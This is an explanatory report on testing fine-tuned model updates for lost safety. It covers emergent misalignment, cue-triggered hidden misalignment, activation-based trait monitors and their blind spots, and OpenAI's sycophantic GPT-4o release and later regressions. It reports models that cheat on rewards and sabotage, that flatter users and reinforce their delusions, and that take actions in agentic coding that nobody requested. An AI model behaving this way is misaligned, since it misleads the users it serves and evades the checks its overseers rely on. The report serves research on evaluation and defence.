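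The two kinds of failure sometimes occur together. Training on Kaplan's harmful advice reduced refusals and increased self-interest in the same model. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that Mistral-7B became broadly misaligned after training on a mostly harmless dataset in which some answers complied with harmful requests. A refusal test may give a useful warning in such cases, but developers can't rely on it.

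Smaller models can also be harder to test. Kaplan cites a study of nine open models in which those fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Asking eight questions hundreds of times doesn't provide that many independent answers.

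For ordinary fine-tuning on sound data, refusals may be the more sensitive measure. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning mostly caused small changes in personality tests for traits such as narcissism, most of them within the noise. At larger amounts of training, fine-tuning with a KL penalty kept these changes smaller than most other methods did. Broad misalignment is mainly a risk when the training data contains something bad, which the developer may not know about.

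### Chat tests and agent tasks

Chat-style tests can also miss misalignment that appears when a model acts as an agent, using tools to complete a task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied a model that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks, collecting rewards without solving the problem. Learning to cheat led to other misbehaviour, including sabotage. The researchers then gave the model more safety training on chat-style prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

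An update gate that repairs failed updates could easily pass a model that is still unsafe as an agent. Developers usually have refusal examples in chat form, so they would train on those and test the model again on similar prompts. The model would pass because the repair worked on the kind of prompt the gate uses. If the product also runs the model as an agent, the gate needs agent tasks too.

The original result comes from a company's own training system. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misalignment appeared only in some cases.

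*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives more direct evidence that ordinary safety benchmarks can't replace agent tests. The researchers fine-tuned models on different records of agents using tools. All the fine-tuned models declined by similar amounts on four standard tests, which cover dangerous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, so a gate built on those tests would have treated them alike. But the models differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. Removing the visibly harmful actions from the training records did not eliminate the misbehavior.

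### Misalignment that needs a cue

Misalignment can also stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These answers showed the same broad misbehaviour as in Betley and colleagues' experiments, not just bad recipes.

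The effect was stronger with code. The researchers mixed insecure code into a set of good chat answers and tested the models with and without a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string.

| Training data | GPT-4o, normal prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, normal prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
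| 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A gate with normal prompts would have recorded almost no change in GPT-4o, even when nine-tenths of the training data was bad.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code alone, training it on 10,000 examples of good chat answers cut its misalignment rate to 0.41% with the coding prompt and nearly zero without it. The 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, from three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions. This supports the finding that some misalignment survived, although the repair removed most of it.

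Some cues that bring back bad behaviour would be hard to guess. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, so that the model doesn't generalise from it. Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on data that otherwise led it to identify as Hitler. The technique mostly worked when they tested the models without a system prompt. But the persona returned almost every time they used the original instruction, and in a substantial share of answers when they used the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

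Even sound training data can cause a narrower version of this problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned a behaviour appropriate to one context and then applied it in another where it was harmful. The models' internal representations of prompts from the two contexts were very similar, so training shifted both in the same direction.

An outside evaluator may not know which cues to try, but a developer running an update gate normally has the new training data. The developer can rewrite the test questions to match the data's topics, format and system prompt, and run them alongside the standard versions. With sequential fine-tuning, the gate should also keep the rewritten questions from earlier rounds, because a cue learned in one round may still work several rounds later. This won't find every trigger, but it would have exposed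 the changes in the fish-recipe and insecure-code cases.

### Reading traits inside the model

Since no test can include every possible prompt, some researchers look for changes inside the model instead. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and others introduced persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can find a persona vector using only a description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor a model during training or to flag training examples likely to shift its personality.

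There is good evidence that some of these patterns influence behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In some cases the feature signalled that a training method would cause misalignment before any appeared in the sampled answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar results in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in these models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

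Nghiem and colleagues turned the idea into a monitor that checks a model repeatedly during fine-tuning. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, flattery and confidence. For each trait $t$, they ran the original model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to do the opposite. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $d_t$. They then measured how far the fine-tuned model had moved along it:

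$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{original}})\cdot d_t$$

Here $\bar h$ is the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts, just before it begins to answer. A statistical model, calibrated on earlier fine-tunes, uses the seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

They tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets that were not used in the calibration. Of the 468 saved versions, 217 were actually above the 6% limit.

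| Measurement used by the monitor | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven unrelated traits, such as humour | 36.9% | not given here |
| Training error on the new task | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the adapter's update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The last row is more evidence against gates that limit only the size of an update. The choice of traits also matters, since unrelated traits did much worse.

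The monitor is better at replacing repeated behaviour tests than at giving early warning. Of 24 dangerous training runs, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the limit, 16 at the same check, and four afterwards. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether the monitor could distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. They trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of the dangerous versions and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, because it used the pattern across all seven traits.

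Reading one trait alone is less reliable. When Kaplan applied the same code to Qwen, training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, although the model's answers had not become more self-interested. Changing only the random seed could move the reading by about 20% of the full shift. Kaplan therefore recommends comparing each update with a matched fine-tune on harmless data, which means training the model twice.

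The monitor's most serious weakness for repeated fine-tuning is that it depends on the model training starts from. A monitor calibrated on a well-behaved model failed when training began from a model that was already misaligned, and recalibrating it did not make it comparably reliable. So if a gate accepts one bad update, the monitor may be least reliable in the next round. Calibration also requires examples of dangerous training. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the bad-advice and extreme-sports datasets from an expanded calibration set, the share of dangerous versions the monitor missed rose to 68.0%.

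A monitor can also miss dangerous versions when the model or training method changes. One calibrated on adapters missed about 22% of dangerous versions after full fine-tuning. A variant of that monitor missed every dangerous version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until it was recalibrated on that model, after which it missed 16.4%. Training on stored refusals might also mislead the monitor, because it rotated Mistral's refusal direction while making the model safer.

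All these methods need the model's activations, which in practice are available only to people who have the weights and to the company that runs the model. Customers who fine-tune a commercial model through an online service usually can't get them. For a reasoning model, testing with reasoning turned off can recover much of the same information, if the service allows it.

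## Release checks at AI companies and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that run commercial models also test updates before release, but they seldom explain how they decide whether to release them. OpenAI did explain after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, within days because the update had made the model too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

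OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out in the week after the update and attributes the sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and describes the training changes, the tests and the decision to release.

### Small changes combined into one update

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, its developers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in a single model. They finish training with reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it.

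The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

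A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each raised the weight of user feedback by 20 percentage points could pass separate tests but together produce a model that flatters users. Adapters that are safe alone but harmful together can pass separate tests in the same way.

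OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Its two accounts give no sycophancy rates and don't compare the update with versions that each left out one change, so readers can't tell from them how much each change contributed.

### How the update passed

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a new version of GPT-4o:

- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
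- Safety evaluations could block a release. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether its behaviour felt right, which OpenAI informally called a "vibe check".
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

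Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

No release test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet turned that work into release tests. It relied on the good test results despite the testers' doubts and released the update.

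OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Which part of the gate failed

None of the release metrics measured sycophancy, and the A/B test favoured it. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, and the test counted thumbs-ups as evidence of quality, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both.

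Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that a threshold was too loose. Stricter pass marks on tests of maths, coding or harmful requests would not have measured flattery, and requiring higher user approval might have favoured it.

The second failure was that OpenAI gave too little weight to human judgement. The testers' doubts were the only warning before release, and OpenAI overruled them because of the A/B results. It later called this "the wrong call". But the doubts were vague, and the company doesn't report how often similar doubts about earlier updates were unfounded. Blocking every update that feels slightly off to someone could stop many good ones.

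Even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI used its existing tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. After the release, the company said it was adding sycophancy tests and would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking updates based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. It planned to offer an optional early-testing phase for some updates and to publicly announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

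### Checks on customers' fine-tuned models

When customers fine-tune a company's model through an online service, the company can use an automatic gate to check the new model before they use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a gate that covers 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions, illicit acts and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Each category has a "predefined pass threshold". If too many tested examples in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

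Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks that Azure runs when customers fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers in any of those categories is too high. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a training run that the checks block.

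Neither company's documentation gives its thresholds or the number of test prompts, so outsiders can't calculate how large a loss of safety must be for each gate to detect it. The data scan also can't prevent the drift that harmless training data causes.

Both companies describe a limit on the fine-tuned model's failures, and neither mentions comparing it with the original model. Such a limit stops slow drift from continuing indefinitely, even though OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an already fine-tuned model. But it allows any loss of safety that stays below the limit. If the original model fails 1% of tests in a category and the limit is 5%, a fine-tuned model that fails 4% passes.

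Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable, so a customer who fine-tunes repeatedly can't tell from that record whether the model is getting closer to the limit. OpenAI shows results by category and also advises customers to run their own evaluations. Neither company lists sycophancy or over-refusal among its categories.

False alarms can also add up across many categories. A harmless model with a 1% chance of failing each of 13 independent tests would fail at least one of them 12% of the time. A customer reported a different problem in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. A fine-tune of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety check, although an earlier one with the same dataset, seed and settings had passed. The training data consisted of data-analysis questions and plans for answering them. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent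 this from happening again, which suggests a fault in the service.

OpenAI will soon have few new models to put through its gate. It closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft announced that it would be the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026 and that customers could use the resulting models until March 2027.

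### Releases with known regressions

A company can also detect a loss of safety and release the model anyway. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. According to the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company wanted to reduce unnecessary dead ends and caveats in everyday conversations, partly in response to user feedback.

The system card, in which OpenAI reports the model's safety tests, compares the model with the two previous versions. The scores are the share of answers without content that OpenAI's policies prohibit.

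| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Biology | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Extremism | 100% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Hate | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Graphic violence | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% |

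Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, the failure rate rose from 7.4% to 13.4% for sexual content and from 7.7% to 10.5% for self-harm, but fell by more than half for nonviolent illicit behaviour. These rates don't measure how often ChatGPT users receive failing answers, because the test prompts are not typical of ordinary use.

OpenAI acknowledged the regressions for sexual content and self-harm. It said the declines for graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour had low statistical significance, although the score for graphic violence fell by 7.1 points, more than any other. A drop of that size would miss the usual 5% significance cutoff only if the test had fewer than about 230 independent prompts per model, so the low significance may only reflect a small test.

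OpenAI also reported that the new model, GPT-5.3, scored above GPT-5.1 and below GPT-5.2 on average. A simple average of the eight scores puts it slightly below both, at 90.5%, compared with 90.9% for GPT-5.1 and 91.6% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have weighted the categories or included other tests. Either average is a poor guide to the other categories because it includes the large gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour.

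The result also depends on the reference model. On hate, the new model was 1.7 points better than GPT-5.2 but 9.1 points worse than GPT-5.1.

Unlike in April 2025, the tests detected the regressions, and the decision to release was a judgement about which losses were acceptable. The table contains no pass marks, so readers can't tell whether a score of 78.1% was close to blocking the release. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI cautioned that the results could change after launch.

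In a later system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding tasks, for example by taking actions nobody had requested. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and released the model. At the same time, it tightened the model's safeguards against cyberattacks so that they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity. It acknowledged that these safeguards could get in the way of harmless users.

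OpenAI also tried to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave in ordinary use by estimating the share of all its answers in production that would violate OpenAI's policies. Earlier research had shown that such estimates could predict whether a very large increase in violations was coming, even though real conditions are hard to recreate. The estimate would still not detect sycophancy unless those policies covered it.

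### Changes under the same model name

Release tests apply to one version of a model, but a company can later give another version the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 had improved on the same task.

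In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a change in behaviour more relevant to safety. They tested how OpenAI's models respond to users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. The language model Kimi K2 played a trusting user in 14 conversations, each with 20 replies from the model under test. Graders looked for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

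Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI describes as the version currently used in ChatGPT. In August 2025, an earlier project using the same 14 opening prompts had found roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in GPT-5. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the opposite ratio. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, so a difference in test procedure probably doesn't explain the change in GPT-5.

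The size of the reversal is less certain, because GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations and there was only one conversation per prompt. Two human graders read the October conversations and found about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour, a much smaller imbalance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also points out that studies of this kind don't state how small a change they can detect.

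The change was an improvement, but developers whose products used that name had no control over it. An app that passed its safety tests in August could have been running on a very different model in October, and a worse model could have reached it the same way.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with ChatGPT. The table shows the human graders' October scores per reply. A score can exceed 1 because graders counted each instance and rated its strength from 1 to 3.

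| Model and access | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour | Sycophancy | Suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as much in ChatGPT as through the API. System prompts, safety filters or differences in the model itself could explain the gap. A gate that tests a model only through the API may therefore make the product look worse than it is. It may also make the product look better than it is, since GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT.

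In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth reply and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. Single-question tests would miss this difference. OpenAI described a similar gap in its first account of the April update, saying it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Developers can reduce the risk of unannounced changes by choosing a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", instead of a name that points to the latest one. This works only until OpenAI retires that version, normally with at least six months' notice for general models and three for specialised ones, including the chat versions. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on the old and new models before switching, and developers can include their own safety tests in that comparison. OpenAI also publishes safety information for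 some updates to existing models. For example, its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for a version of GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026.
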